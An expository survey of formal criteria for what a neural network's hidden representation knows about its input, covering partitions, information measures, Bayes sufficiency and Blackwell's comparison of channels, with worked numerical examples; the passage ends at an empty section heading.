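# Formal criteria for what a hidden representation knows about its input

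## What does it mean to say that a representation divides inputs into classes?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues, 2025) writes the simplest design, the feedforward network, as a chain of functions that alternates between a linear map with a constant shift and a fixed nonlinear function applied to every entry. The lists in the middle of the chain are the network's internal states. Training adjusts the maps until the final output is good, but nobody chooses what the internal states mean. The state of a chosen part of the network when given an input x is a *representation* of x, written h(x).

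*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a language model as a function from finite strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to a list of scores, one for each possible next token. The scores are used to choose the next token. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position at every layer. "The representation at layer 7" can therefore mean all of the vectors at that layer or only the vector at one position, often the last. This choice matters because in most language models the vector at position three depends only on the first three tokens, so it cannot distinguish two texts that first differ at the fourth token.

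Results also depend on which layer is examined. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied several reading tools to "model organisms", language models that researchers had trained to have a known quirk. One tool, the logit lens, feeds an intermediate state into the model's final scoring step to see which words score highest. At layer 7, a middle layer, the logit lens scored at or below the noise floor in almost every case, and the one signal it found was roughly a tenth as strong as at layers 14 and 15. Steering, which means adding a vector to the states and observing how behaviour changes, worked better at the middle layer for a quirk about Italian food and better at the later layers for a quirk about military submarines. When a tool works less well at one layer, that layer may lack the information or may hold it in a form the tool cannot read. Distinguishing these cases requires a definition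 of a state's content that does not refer to any tool.

### Cells

One such definition depends only on which inputs share a state, not on the numbers in the state. It groups all inputs with the same h(x) into one cell. Every input lies in exactly one cell, so the cells form a *partition of inputs*. Mathematicians also describe this partition as the kernel of h, the relation that holds between x and x′ exactly when h(x) = h(x′). Anything that uses only h(x) must treat all inputs in a cell alike.

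Relabelling the states does not change the partition. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) illustrates this with two small programs. One returns 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd number, and the other returns the words "Even" and "Odd". The outputs differ, but the kernels are identical. Rotating a network layer's vectors, rescaling them or shuffling the neurons likewise leaves the partition unchanged, so long as different states stay different. The paper traces the idea to a little-read 1953 note by Claude Shannon, who identified the information in a signal with the set of all its one-to-one recodings. A drawback of this definition is that it treats a state and its encryption under a fixed key as equivalent, since encryption also preserves the partition.

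As a running example, let x be a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight values equally likely. Suppose we can read a network's representation at three places, A, B and C, which need not follow one another.

| Layer | State | Binary digits of x that it keeps | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x mod 4 (the remainder after dividing by 4) | middle and last | {0,4} {1,5} {2,6} {3,7} |
| B | floor(x/2) (half of x, rounded down) | first and middle | {0,1} {2,3} {4,5} {6,7} |
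| C | x mod 2 | last | {0,2,4,6} {1,3,5,7} |

Layer A *refines* layer C, meaning that every cell of A fits inside a cell of C, so A draws every distinction that C draws. Hunt and colleagues state an equivalent condition for functions in general, by which a representation g refines another, f, exactly when some function p satisfies f(x) = p(g(x)) for every x. If such a p exists, inputs with the same g-state have the same f-state. Conversely, if g refines f, then f takes only one value on each cell of g, and p can send the corresponding state of g to that value. For layers A and C, p(a) = a mod 2. So the coarser layer's state could be computed from the finer layer's. Blum-Smith and colleagues follow this link, from being able to distinguish to being able to express, through several branches of mathematics and give cases where it fails. It always holds on a finite set of inputs with no limit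 on p.

Between A and B no such function exists in either direction. A merges 0 with 4, which B separates, and B merges 0 with 1, which A separates. Refinement is therefore only a partial order, and a partition with more cells need not refine one with fewer. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example from finance in which a bank's funding conditions are worse either today or tomorrow, in either of two economic environments, making four possible states. One forecaster sorts the states into three cells and another sorts them into two, but only the one with two cells can always tell which day is worse.

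### Two layers at once

Together, A and B separate any two inputs that either layer separates. The resulting partition is called the *join*, and its cells are the non-empty overlaps of a cell of A with a cell of B. For example, {0,4} and {0,1} overlap in {0}. Every other non-empty overlap also contains a single number, so the two states together identify x.

The *meet*, or finest common coarsening, holds what can be computed from either layer alone. Two inputs are in the same cell of the meet if you can get from one to the other in steps that each stay within a cell of A or a cell of B. For example, 0 shares a cell of A with 4, 4 shares a cell of B with 5, 5 shares a cell of A with 1, and 1 shares a cell of B with 0. No step leads out of this group, so {0,1,4,5} is one cell of the meet, and the remaining numbers, {2,3,6,7}, form the other. These two cells record the middle binary digit of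 x, which is all that A and B share.

The meet can put two inputs in the same class even when both layers separate them. Layer A separates 0 from 5 by the last digit and layer B by the first, but the meet puts 0 and 5 together because no single yes-or-no fact computable from each layer tells them apart.

Any two partitions of a set have a join and a meet, so the partitions form a lattice. A set of eight inputs has 4,140 partitions. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) counts at least four early works that independently reached the idea of a common part, including Shannon's note, a paper by Gács and Körner, and the work of the economist Robert Aumann.

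### What a reader of the layer knows

Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* gives a mathematical account of what players in a game know. In the approach it calls semantic, each player has a partition of the possible states of the world, and each cell contains states that the player cannot tell apart. An event is any set of states. The player *knows* an event at a given state when the cell containing that state lies entirely inside the event. The same definition applies to a layer if we replace states of the world with inputs and the player with a reader of the layer. The knowledge operator K then sends an event E to the set K(E) of inputs whose entire cell lies inside E.

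In layer A, the event "x is odd" is {1,3,5,7}, which consists of two whole cells, {1,5} and {3,7}. A reader of A therefore knows that x is odd whenever it is, and knows that x is even at every other input. The event "x is at least 4" is {4,5,6,7}. It contains no whole cell, because each cell pairs a number below 4 with one that is not, so a reader of A never knows that x is at least 4. The event "x is not 0" contains three of the four cells, so the reader knows it at 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. At 4 the event is true, but the reader does not know it, because 0 produces the same state.

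It follows that whatever the reader knows is true, because every input lies in its own cell. The reader also knows all the logical consequences of what they know. If the reader doesn't know an event, they know that they don't know it, because the inputs where K fails also make up whole cells.

These are the powers of an ideal reader. Hunt and colleagues describe the cell at an input as the most that an observer who knows the function can deduce from its output. The reader of A must therefore know how A treats every input, which is feasible for eight inputs but not for all possible prompts. Their paper also describes a program that returns 1 for even numbers and runs forever on odd ones. It has the same kernel as the two parity programs above, but someone waiting for its output never learns that a number is odd. A network's forward pass always halts, so it avoids this problem, but extracting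 a distinction present in a state can still take far more computation than any actual reader has.

With two readers, the meet also determines what is common knowledge between them. Aumann in 1976 defined an event as common knowledge at a state when the cell of the meet containing that state lies inside the event, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* sets out. In the earlier example, the event is "x is not 0". At x = 7, the reader of A and the reader of B both know it, and it is common knowledge because the cell of the meet, {2,3,6,7}, does not contain 0. At x = 5, both readers still know it, but it is not common knowledge because the cell, {0,1,4,5}, contains 0. The reader of B cannot rule out that x is 4, and at 4 the reader of A would not know that x is not 0.

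### Amounts of information

A partition shows which inputs a layer distinguishes, but measuring how much it distinguishes requires probabilities. The *entropy* of a state, H, is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over all its possible values, where p is the probability of each value, and is measured in bits. The entropy is 3 bits for x, 2 bits each for A and B, and 1 bit for C. Ellerman (2009), in *Counting Distinctions*, interprets entropy as the average number of two-cell partitions, or yes-or-no questions, that together make the same distinctions.

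*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces the entropy of X. The input x has 3 bits of entropy, and 1 bit remains once A is known, so I(x;A) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The state of A determines the state of C, so H(C|A) = 0, which is another way of saying that A refines C. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) reports that Shannon ordered signals by this same condition. For A and B, H(A|B) and I(A;B) are both 1 bit.

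Entropy alone does not distinguish A from B, although they keep different digits. Shannon pointed out the same limitation of his own measure in the 1953 note, writing that two sources can produce information at the same rate without producing the same information.

Positive mutual information also does not always mean that two layers share something either could compute. The two measures agree in the running example, where the layers have one bit of mutual information and share one digit. They differ if there are three equally likely inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and one layer merges 0 and 1 while the other merges 1 and 2. The layers' mutual information is then about 0.25 bits, but the trail from 0 reaches 1 and then 2, so the meet has a single cell and the layers have no exact common part.

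Two layers can determine a quantity together even when neither carries any information about it alone. Let T be 1 when the first and last digits of x differ, that is, for x = 1, 3, 4 and 6. A contains the last digit but not the first, so T is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every state of A. The same is true for B. Each layer therefore has zero bits about T, but the pair determines T completely. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, make this point with a pair of coins and conclude that what an observation reveals about the world and what it reveals about a chosen quantity need separate partitions. The partition for T groups together states that leave the same probabilities for T. It has one cell for A, one for B, and two for A and B together. Checking layers one at a time can therefore miss information that they carry only jointly.

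Measuring information in bits also assumes a particular idea of usefulness. Gottwald and Braun define information more generally as the drop in expected loss that knowledge of a partition allows, for any chosen loss function. Suppose the task is to guess x under squared error. With no knowledge, the best guess is 3.5 and the expected loss is 5.25. Reading A lowers the expected loss to 4, because the two numbers in each cell are four apart, while reading B lowers it to 0.25. Although both layers provide 2 bits, B removes four times as much error as A. Under every loss function, however, refining a partition never raises the lowest achievable expected loss.

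The counterpart for mutual information is the *data processing inequality*. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as when one layer feeds the next and nothing else reaches it. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof splits the information in the pair (Y,Z) in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X. The second term on the right cannot be negative. Computing C from A illustrates the inequality, since the information about x falls from 2 bits to 1.

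In a network, then, the whole state of a later layer cannot separate inputs that the whole state of an earlier layer has merged, unless a connection bypasses the earlier layer. The partition at a single token position can still become finer from layer to layer, because its vector at first depends on little more than its own token and then takes in information from other positions. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, therefore, a stronger logit lens signal at layer 14 than at layer 7 cannot come from distinctions that the whole state at layer 7 lacked. Either the information moved to the positions where the logit lens was applied, or it changed into a form that the lens could decode.

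Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, defines a second measure more directly from the partition. *Logical entropy* is the probability that two independent random draws land in different cells, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared cell probabilities. It is 1 − 4·(1/4)² = 3/4 for A, 3/4 for B, 1/2 for C and 7/8 for x itself. Corrado Gini published the formula in 1912, and Alan Turing used its complement, the "repeat rate", in wartime codebreaking. Ellerman prefers logical entropy partly because it is a true measure on pairs of inputs, so overlaps are never negative, whereas Shannon's formula for a three-way overlap gives −1 bit for the first digit, the last digit and T. However, two independent fair digits have a logical mutual information of 1/4, rather than the zero that most people expect and Shannon's measure gives, because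 two draws will sometimes differ in both digits by chance.

### Continuous inputs and noisy states

Partitions suffice for text, which comes in finite strings. Theorists often model images, sounds and physical measurements as continuous, and then a single cell can have probability zero, so calculating the probability of E given that cell would mean dividing by zero. Probability theory avoids this by using *sigma-algebras*, which are collections of events that include the complement of every member and the union of any countable list of members.

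The smallest sigma-algebra containing a partition's cells can omit events that the cells determine. Gottwald and Braun repeat a standard example on the interval from 0 to 1, where one partition cuts the interval at 1/2 and the other puts every point in its own cell. The second is the finest possible partition, but the smallest sigma-algebra containing its cells holds only sets that are countable or have a countable complement, and the lower half of the interval is not such a set. By that construction, someone who knows the exact point would not know which half it is in. For partitions that come from a measurable function, the remedy is to admit every measurable set that is a union of cells, countable or not. Refinement then becomes containment of one sigma-algebra in another, up to events of probability zero. Aumann's operator needs the same precaution. Green (2010), in *Events Concerning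 Knowledge*, shows that with uncountably many cells the operator can turn an event that has a probability into a set with no defined probability, and that this cannot happen when a measurable function induces the partition. The layers of ordinary networks are measurable functions.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, accordingly describes a representation by the sigma-algebra it generates, which also does not depend on how the classes are labelled. He also warns against inferring containment from a probe, a predictor trained to read some quantity from the states. A probe may fail because the information is absent, but it may equally fail because the probe was too weak, the sample too small or the optimisation poor.

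Some networks add random numbers to their states, so one input can produce several states and no longer has a fixed cell. Suppose that a noisy version of C gives the correct parity nine times in ten. Every input can produce either state, so a reader of the state can never rule out any input and, in Aumann's sense, knows nothing beyond the trivial. Yet the state still has about 0.53 bits of information about x. The right description of a noisy layer is a *channel* (also called an experiment), which is a rule that gives the probability of each state for each input. An ordinary layer is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. The Blackwell order, which ranks channels by their usefulness for decisions, extends refinement to the noisy case.

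### Three uses

Researchers want this vocabulary for three tasks. One is comparing layers, but the vocabulary alone does not rank A and B. Any single score that ranks them depends on an added assumption about what the representation is for.

We can also use the classes to measure what a model discards. A loses the first digit of x, which is one bit. Whether that loss matters depends on the task. A representation is *sufficient* for a task when it keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the task. A is sufficient for reporting the parity of x but useless for reporting whether x is at least 4.

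The hardest task is defining latent knowledge, which is information that a model has but does not express in its answers. Suppose that a network contains layer A and answers only with the parity of x. A reader can determine the middle digit from A but not from the answer. If a finer partition were enough for latent knowledge, the middle digit would count, but almost every network would also have latent knowledge, because its first layer usually separates far more inputs than its answers do. A useful definition must also require, for instance, that a reader with realistic means could extract the distinction or that the network uses it.

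## When does a representation keep everything a task requires?

Statisticians first asked this question about datasets. In the early 1920s Ronald Fisher introduced the *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all of a dataset's information about an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin. A statistic is any function of the data, so it divides datasets into cells as a layer divides inputs.

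### Three tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the possible results of three tosses are the binary numbers 000 to 111, which are the inputs 0 to 7 of the running example. A sequence with T heads has probability θ^T(1−θ)^(3−T). Given that T = 1, the sequences 001, 010 and 100 each have probability 1/3, whatever θ is. Only the order of the tosses is still unknown, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficiency* points out that the order does not depend on θ.

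A statistic T is sufficient for θ when the distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University recommend describing sufficiency through the partition that T induces, which here groups sequences by their number of 1s: {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110}, {111}.

The factorization theorem of Fisher and Jerzy Neyman gives an easier check. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

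p(x; θ) = g(T(x); θ) · k(x),

where k does not involve θ. For discrete data the proof is short. If T is sufficient, take g to be the probability of the observed value of T and k to be the probability of x given that value. Conversely, if p splits this way, g is constant within a cell, so it cancels when we calculate the probability of x given its cell, and θ disappears.

Layer A of the running example fails the test. It keeps only the last two digits, so it merges 000 with 100. Given that the input is one of these two, the probability that it is 100 is θ, so the discarded first toss carried information about θ.

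Many statistics are sufficient, including the whole sequence of tosses and the number of heads together with the first toss. Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé therefore studied the *minimal* sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Its partition is the coarsest sufficient one. Balakrishnan (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, gives a test for it: T is minimal sufficient if the ratio p(y; θ)/p(x; θ) does not depend on θ exactly when T(x) = T(y). For the coin, the ratio is (θ/(1−θ)) raised to the difference in the number of heads, which is constant in θ only when the two sequences have the same number of heads. The test guarantees minimality because, if another sufficient statistic S has S(x) = S(y), factorization makes the ratio independent of θ, and so T(x) = T(y). Different minimal sufficient statistics, such as the number of heads and twice that number,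 all give the same partition.

How far we can compress depends on the assumed model. For Poisson counts, the sum is enough. For measurements from a Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, the minimal sufficient statistic is the complete sorted list, so we can discard only the order.

### From parameters to predictions

A neural network usually receives an input x and must predict a target Y, such as a label or the next token, where the joint distribution of X and Y is fixed. A representation h is *predictively sufficient* when Y is independent of X given h(X). This means P(Y|x) = P(Y|h(x)) for every input x that can occur, so someone who already knows h(x) would not change their forecast after seeing x. In terms of mutual information, the condition is I(X;Y|h(X)) = 0, which makes the data processing inequality I(h(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) an equality.

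The minimal sufficient partition groups inputs with the same forecast P(Y|x). If h is predictively sufficient and h(x) = h(x′), then P(Y|x) = P(Y|h(x)) = P(Y|x′). Inputs that h merges therefore have the same forecast, so h's partition refines the grouping by forecast. This grouping is itself sufficient, because averaging identical forecasts within a cell gives the same forecast.

If the input determines the target, each cell of this partition contains the inputs that share one answer. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Task-Aware Identifiability* that if two states of the world produce the same distribution of readings, no number of independent readings through the same channel can distinguish them. If the two states are equally likely and require different answers, any rule for choosing between those answers is wrong half the time.

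van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *A Theory of Feature Learning*, connect predictive sufficiency to loss. They show that the least possible extra loss from using features instead of raw inputs equals an average *regret*, the cost of acting on P(Y|h(x)) when the truth is P(Y|x). A predictively sufficient representation has no regret under any loss. The converse also holds, by a theorem that belongs to the comparison of representations across all decisions. But most networks face one loss, and one loss may call for much less than the full forecast.

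### The loss decides which distinctions matter

Sevetlidis builds this dependence into the definition by fixing the joint distribution and a loss. A *Bayes action* for an input is an output with the lowest expected loss given that input. A representation is *Bayes-sufficient* if some function of its state, called a head, outputs a Bayes action for every input, except on a set of probability zero.

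When each input has only one Bayes action, grouping inputs by that action gives a partition that Sevetlidis calls the *Bayes quotient*. His main theorem is that the Bayes-sufficient representations are exactly the refinements of this quotient. This follows from the previous section, since a head can compute the Bayes action from h(x) exactly when h refines the quotient. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) reaches the same coarsest partition for a decision-maker with a fixed set of consequences.

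| Loss | What it penalises | The Bayes quotient groups inputs by |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | any wrong label, equally | most probable label |
| Squared | squared distance from a numerical target | mean of Y given x |
| Brier (two labels) | squared distance between the forecast probability and the 0-or-1 outcome | P(Y=1 given x) |
| Log | minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label | full list of label probabilities |

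For log loss, the requirement is therefore predictive sufficiency again. The other losses can let a representation merge more inputs, but they can't all be ranked from coarse to fine. Let Y be 0, 1 or 2. One input gives these values probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Y has mean 0.8 for both inputs, so squared loss lets a representation merge them. Zero-one loss does not, because their most probable labels are 1 and 0. The reverse holds for inputs with the same most probable label but different means.

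In a middle case, the loss is unknown but belongs to a known family. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) defines statistics of Y's distribution as sufficient for a family if they determine a nearly optimal action for every loss in the family. If Y lies between 0 and 1 and the losses change at a bounded rate, the probabilities that Y falls in each of about 1/ε equal intervals are enough to choose an action whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible.

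### Four inputs, two losses

Suppose four equally likely inputs, x₁ to x₄, have P(Y=1|x) equal to 0.05, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.95. To minimize log loss, a representation must separate them into at least three cells, because only x₃ and x₄ have the same probability. Two cells are enough for zero-one loss, since the best guess is 0 for x₁ and 1 for the rest. The table also includes a two-cell partition that groups the inputs differently. Each row assumes the best possible head.

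| Cells | Error rate | Extra log loss (bits) | Extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} {x₂} {x₃, x₄} | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| {x₁} {x₂, x₃, x₄} | 15% | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| {x₁, x₂} {x₃, x₄} | 17.5% | 0.121 | 0.031 |

The extra log loss from predicting with h(X) instead of the raw input X is I(Y;X|h(X)), the information about the target that the representation has lost. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) applies this identity to representations. The best head outputs P(Y|h(x)) and has expected log loss H(Y|h(X)). The best achievable loss with the raw input is H(Y|X), and the difference between the two is the conditional mutual information. In the cell {x₂, x₃, x₄}, the best forecast is the average, about 0.817, which is too high for x₂ and too low for the others.

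The partition {x₁, x₂} {x₃, x₄} keeps slightly more information about Y than {x₁} {x₂, x₃, x₄} (0.371 bits against 0.367), but it leads to more classification errors because it merges two inputs that need different answers. Ranking incomplete representations by mutual information can therefore lead to choosing the worse classifier.

### When several actions are optimal

If we add an input x₅ with P(Y=1|x₅) = 0.5, both answers are equally good for it under zero-one loss, so a representation can merge x₅ with x₁ or with the other three inputs. Either choice gives a sufficient partition with two cells. Neither partition refines the other, and their meet, which puts all five inputs in one cell, is not sufficient. So there is no longer a single coarsest sufficient partition.

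For such cases Sevetlidis replaces the quotient with a common-action condition, which requires that in each cell one action be optimal for all the inputs, again ignoring sets of probability zero. Checking the inputs in pairs is not enough, because if the optimal actions for three inputs are {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}, any two inputs share an optimal action but no action is optimal for all three.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, sets a stricter requirement: the representation must determine the complete set of optimal actions, including ties. This restores a unique coarsest partition, which Simas calls the optimizer quotient. In the example it has three cells, one containing only x₅, although choosing an optimal action doesn't require giving x₅ its own cell.

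Simas also gives an example where a decision looks clear even though the representation is insufficient. A controller with two binary hazard sensors should brake at 00, steer at 01 and continue at 10 and 11. Without the second sensor, it cannot distinguish 00 from 01. Braking has the higher average score over those two configurations, so the controller still has a definite best choice. That choice is wrong at 01, which occurs a quarter of the time if all four configurations are equally likely.

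Sufficiency also depends on the range of inputs. Simas examined a fixed digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values, and looked for the fewest blocks that determine its prediction. Eleven blocks were enough for the 510 distinct images held out for testing, but fifteen were needed for every possible combination of values. He also proves that, when a system is given as a circuit rather than a full table, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete, as hard as checking that a logical formula is true under every assignment. Agreement on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a representation suffices for all prompts.

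### Asking only for the fewest errors

Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*, approach the gap between information and accuracy through sequences of ever better representations U₁, U₂ and so on. They define three kinds of sufficiency:

- *Information sufficiency*: I(Uᵢ;Y) approaches I(X;Y), so in the limit no information about the label is missing.
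- *Operational sufficiency*: the lowest error rate achievable from Uᵢ approaches the lowest achievable from X.
- *Weak information sufficiency*: I(Ũ;Y|Uᵢ) approaches zero, where Ũ is the best guess of the label from the full input. In the limit, telling a reader of Uᵢ that best guess would add nothing about Y.

For a single representation, operational sufficiency is Bayes sufficiency under zero-one loss. Silva and colleagues add an information-based condition, weak information sufficiency, and prove that it always implies operational sufficiency and that the two are equivalent when the best classification rule is unique. Uniqueness matters because, as before, a representation can support one optimal rule without determining which label another optimal rule would assign.

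Their example has two equally likely labels. X follows a normal distribution centred at K for one label and at −K for the other, so the best guess depends only on the sign of X. Each representation records only whether X is below, inside or above a narrow band around zero. As the band shrinks, the error rate approaches the lowest possible, but some information about the label is still lost. Values of X far from zero are stronger evidence than values close to it, and the representation doesn't distinguish between them when they fall on the same side of the band. When K and the standard deviation are both 1, X provides about 0.49 bits of information about the label, and its sign alone provides about 0.37.

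A representation that preserves all the information about the label also preserves the best achievable accuracy, but it may keep far more than that accuracy requires. Silva and colleagues acknowledge a practical drawback of the weaker condition, which is to preserve only the best achievable accuracy. It refers to the best guess from the full input, which a learner does not know in advance.

### Sufficient is not minimal

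Every refinement of a sufficient representation is also sufficient. The raw input is always sufficient, and so is any layer that never merges two inputs. A *Bayes-minimal* representation partitions inputs exactly as the Bayes quotient does, so it keeps only the distinctions that the loss requires. Appending the time of day to a minimal representation for recognising digits leaves it sufficient but no longer minimal.

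The lowest achievable loss is the same for the minimal representation and for all its refinements, so a network with perfect predictions might carry a great deal of unrelated information or none. Methods such as the information bottleneck therefore add an explicit reward for compression.

A minimal representation can also become insufficient when the goal changes. Sevetlidis calls a change of loss with the same data *loss shift*, and proves that a representation minimal for one loss is insufficient for any loss with a strictly finer quotient. No head, however powerful, can recover the missing distinctions. In the four-input example, a network that kept only the best guess could never learn to report that the two outcomes are almost equally likely for x₂.

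### What trained encoders keep

Sevetlidis first tested these distinctions on a distribution whose quotients he could calculate. A sign S takes two values and a level T takes five, and all ten combinations are equally likely. P(Y=1) is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 when S is positive, depending on T, and one minus those values when S is negative. The best guess of Y depends only on S, but minimizing log loss requires both S and T. The best accuracy is 75% with either S alone or the pair (S,T), while the best log loss is 0.5623 nats with S alone and 0.5038 with the pair (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding an irrelevant variable with seven values to the pair leaves the best loss at 0.5038. But with 10,000 training examples, the measured loss rose from 0.5043 to 0.5073, because the head had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of ten.

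He then trained neural encoders on continuous, noisy inputs generated from S and T. Some learned to output the best guess and others to output the probability, each with either a tight bottleneck or a wider state. He froze the encoders and tested whether probes could recover S, T and the exact combination. The table gives average accuracy over 30 runs.

| Encoder | S (chance 50%) | T (chance 20%) | S and T together (chance 10%) |
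|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, tight | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Best guess, wide | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Probability, tight | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Untrained, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |

Judging by the probe, the tight encoder trained on best guesses comes close to the minimal partition, since its figure in the last column is near the 20% that knowing S alone would give. The wide encoder keeps some of T, although its training never rewarded that. But T is slightly harder to recover from the wide encoder than from an untrained network, so training appears to have suppressed the level rather than failed to pick it out.

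Sevetlidis ran a test on photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images, using 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families. Each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family, so the three labels form a chain of refinements. He started from a ResNet-18, an image network already trained on general photographs, and trained versions to recognise families, genera or species. All three kinds had versions with states of 512 numbers, and families and species also had versions with 64. He then used linear probes to predict the labels from the frozen states, with 2,770 test images and five runs.

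The probe identified the species 42.9% of the time from the wide encoder trained on families, far more than a family label alone would allow. With the narrow family encoder, species accuracy fell to 31.5%, while family accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.3%. Species accuracy was 54.2% with the wide encoder trained on species and 51.5% with the narrow one. It was 46.2% with the original network, before any of this training, so learning families made species harder for the probe to identify. Probes trained on shuffled species labels scored below 0.5%, so the probe's own capacity does not explain these results.

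These results fit the pattern the theory suggests, but they do not measure partitions. A state of 64 real numbers, or even of one, can take a different value for every photograph, so a linear probe's accuracy can drop even if the encoder has not merged any species.

The experiments on loss shift come closer to measuring the loss itself. Sevetlidis trained an encoder to classify through a single number with added noise, froze it, and trained a new nonlinear head to forecast probabilities. On a version of the S and T problem with ten levels, the frozen encoder reached a log loss of 0.516 nats, compared with 0.499 for a network trained directly on the inputs and 0.562 for the ideal forecast from S alone. All three had about 75% accuracy. The encoder had therefore lost about a quarter of what a minimal classifier would lose. Training it further under log loss reduced its log loss to 0.500 nats.

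He also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with the distribution of labels that people gave each one. Keeping only the majority label increases the loss in predicting those distributions by at least 0.095 nats overall and 0.497 on the most ambiguous tenth of the images. An encoder trained on majority labels and then frozen reached a log loss of 0.936, against 0.769 for one trained on the full distributions. This comparison is less clean than the synthetic one because the encoder trained on full distributions also predicted the majority label more accurately (76.5% against 70.1%), so some of its advantage may come from being a better classifier overall.

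## When is one representation more informative than another, and by how much?

Refinement ranks two layers only when one draws every distinction the other draws, and it does not apply to noisy states. A loss function ranks any two representations, but a different loss may reverse the ranking. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell asked instead when one source of observations is at least as good as another for every decision based on it.

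### Blackwell's theorem

A decision problem has an unknown state of the world, a probability for each state, a list of actions, and a payoff for each combination of state and action. A decision maker sees the output of a channel and then chooses an action. We can write a finite channel as a matrix with one column for each state and one row for each observation. Each entry is the probability of that observation given that state, so every column sums to 1.

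A channel Q is a *garbling* of a channel P if someone who sees P's output can produce Q's output by further processing, possibly random, without looking at the state again. In matrix form, Q = GP, where each column of G gives the probabilities of Q's observations after one particular observation of P. Blackwell's theorem says that two conditions are equivalent:

- In every decision problem, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as the best expected payoff with Q.
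- Q is a garbling of P.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give a short argument that a garbling is never better than the original channel. Suppose that Q = GP and that someone has a good rule for acting on the output of Q. If they see the output of P instead, they can pass it through G and apply the same rule. Each action then has the same probability in every state as it did under Q, so the expected payoff is the same, and the best rule for P does at least as well.

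The converse is harder, because we have to find a matrix G when all we know is how payoffs compare. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, follows a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick and obtains G from a game between a critic and an imitator. The critic chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each pair of a state and a possible observation of Q. The imitator chooses a garbling G of P. The critic's payoff is the expected loss under the imitation GP minus the expected loss under the real Q, with all states equally likely.

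Against any one table, the imitator can hold the critic's winnings to zero or less. The table defines a decision problem in which the action is to name an observation of Q. Someone with Q can name what they see. By assumption, someone with P can do at least as well, and their rule is a garbling because it turns observations of P into observations of Q. By the minimax theorem, a single G then holds the winnings to zero or less against every table. If GP made some observation more likely than Q does in some state, the critic could win by putting a loss of 1 on that entry and 0 everywhere else. So no entry of GP exceeds the matching entry of Q. Since the columns of both matrices sum to 1, GP = Q.

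*The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) shows that it is enough to compare payoffs under one set of state probabilities, provided none is zero. The choice of probabilities doesn't matter because doubling a state's weight has the same effect on decisions as doubling every payoff in that state, and the theorem already covers all payoffs.

Q is a garbling of P if some matrix G with non-negative entries and columns that sum to 1 satisfies GP = Q. These conditions are linear in the entries of G, so standard software can quickly find such a matrix, or show that none exists, by solving a linear program. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* searches numerically for such a matrix between a channel with three observations and a coarser one with two. The search reproduces the coarser channel from the finer one almost exactly, but in the other direction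 the best matrix leaves an error of 0.144.

The order of multiplication depends on whether states are in rows or columns. Börgers, QuantEcon, and Bertschinger and Rauh put states in rows, so they write a garbling as Q = PG. Rauh and colleagues and *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) put states in columns, so the garbling matrix goes on the left. With states in columns, PG scrambles the state before the channel receives it, so a linear program with the matrices in the wrong order tests a different relation. Rauh and colleagues call this scrambling a pre-garbling and show that it can make a channel more useful. In their example, a channel transmits one of two states perfectly and misreports the other a tenth of the time. Swapping the two states beforehand moves the noise to the state where it does less harm, which raises the best expected payoff in one decision problem from 1.4 to 1.45.

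### Noiseless layers

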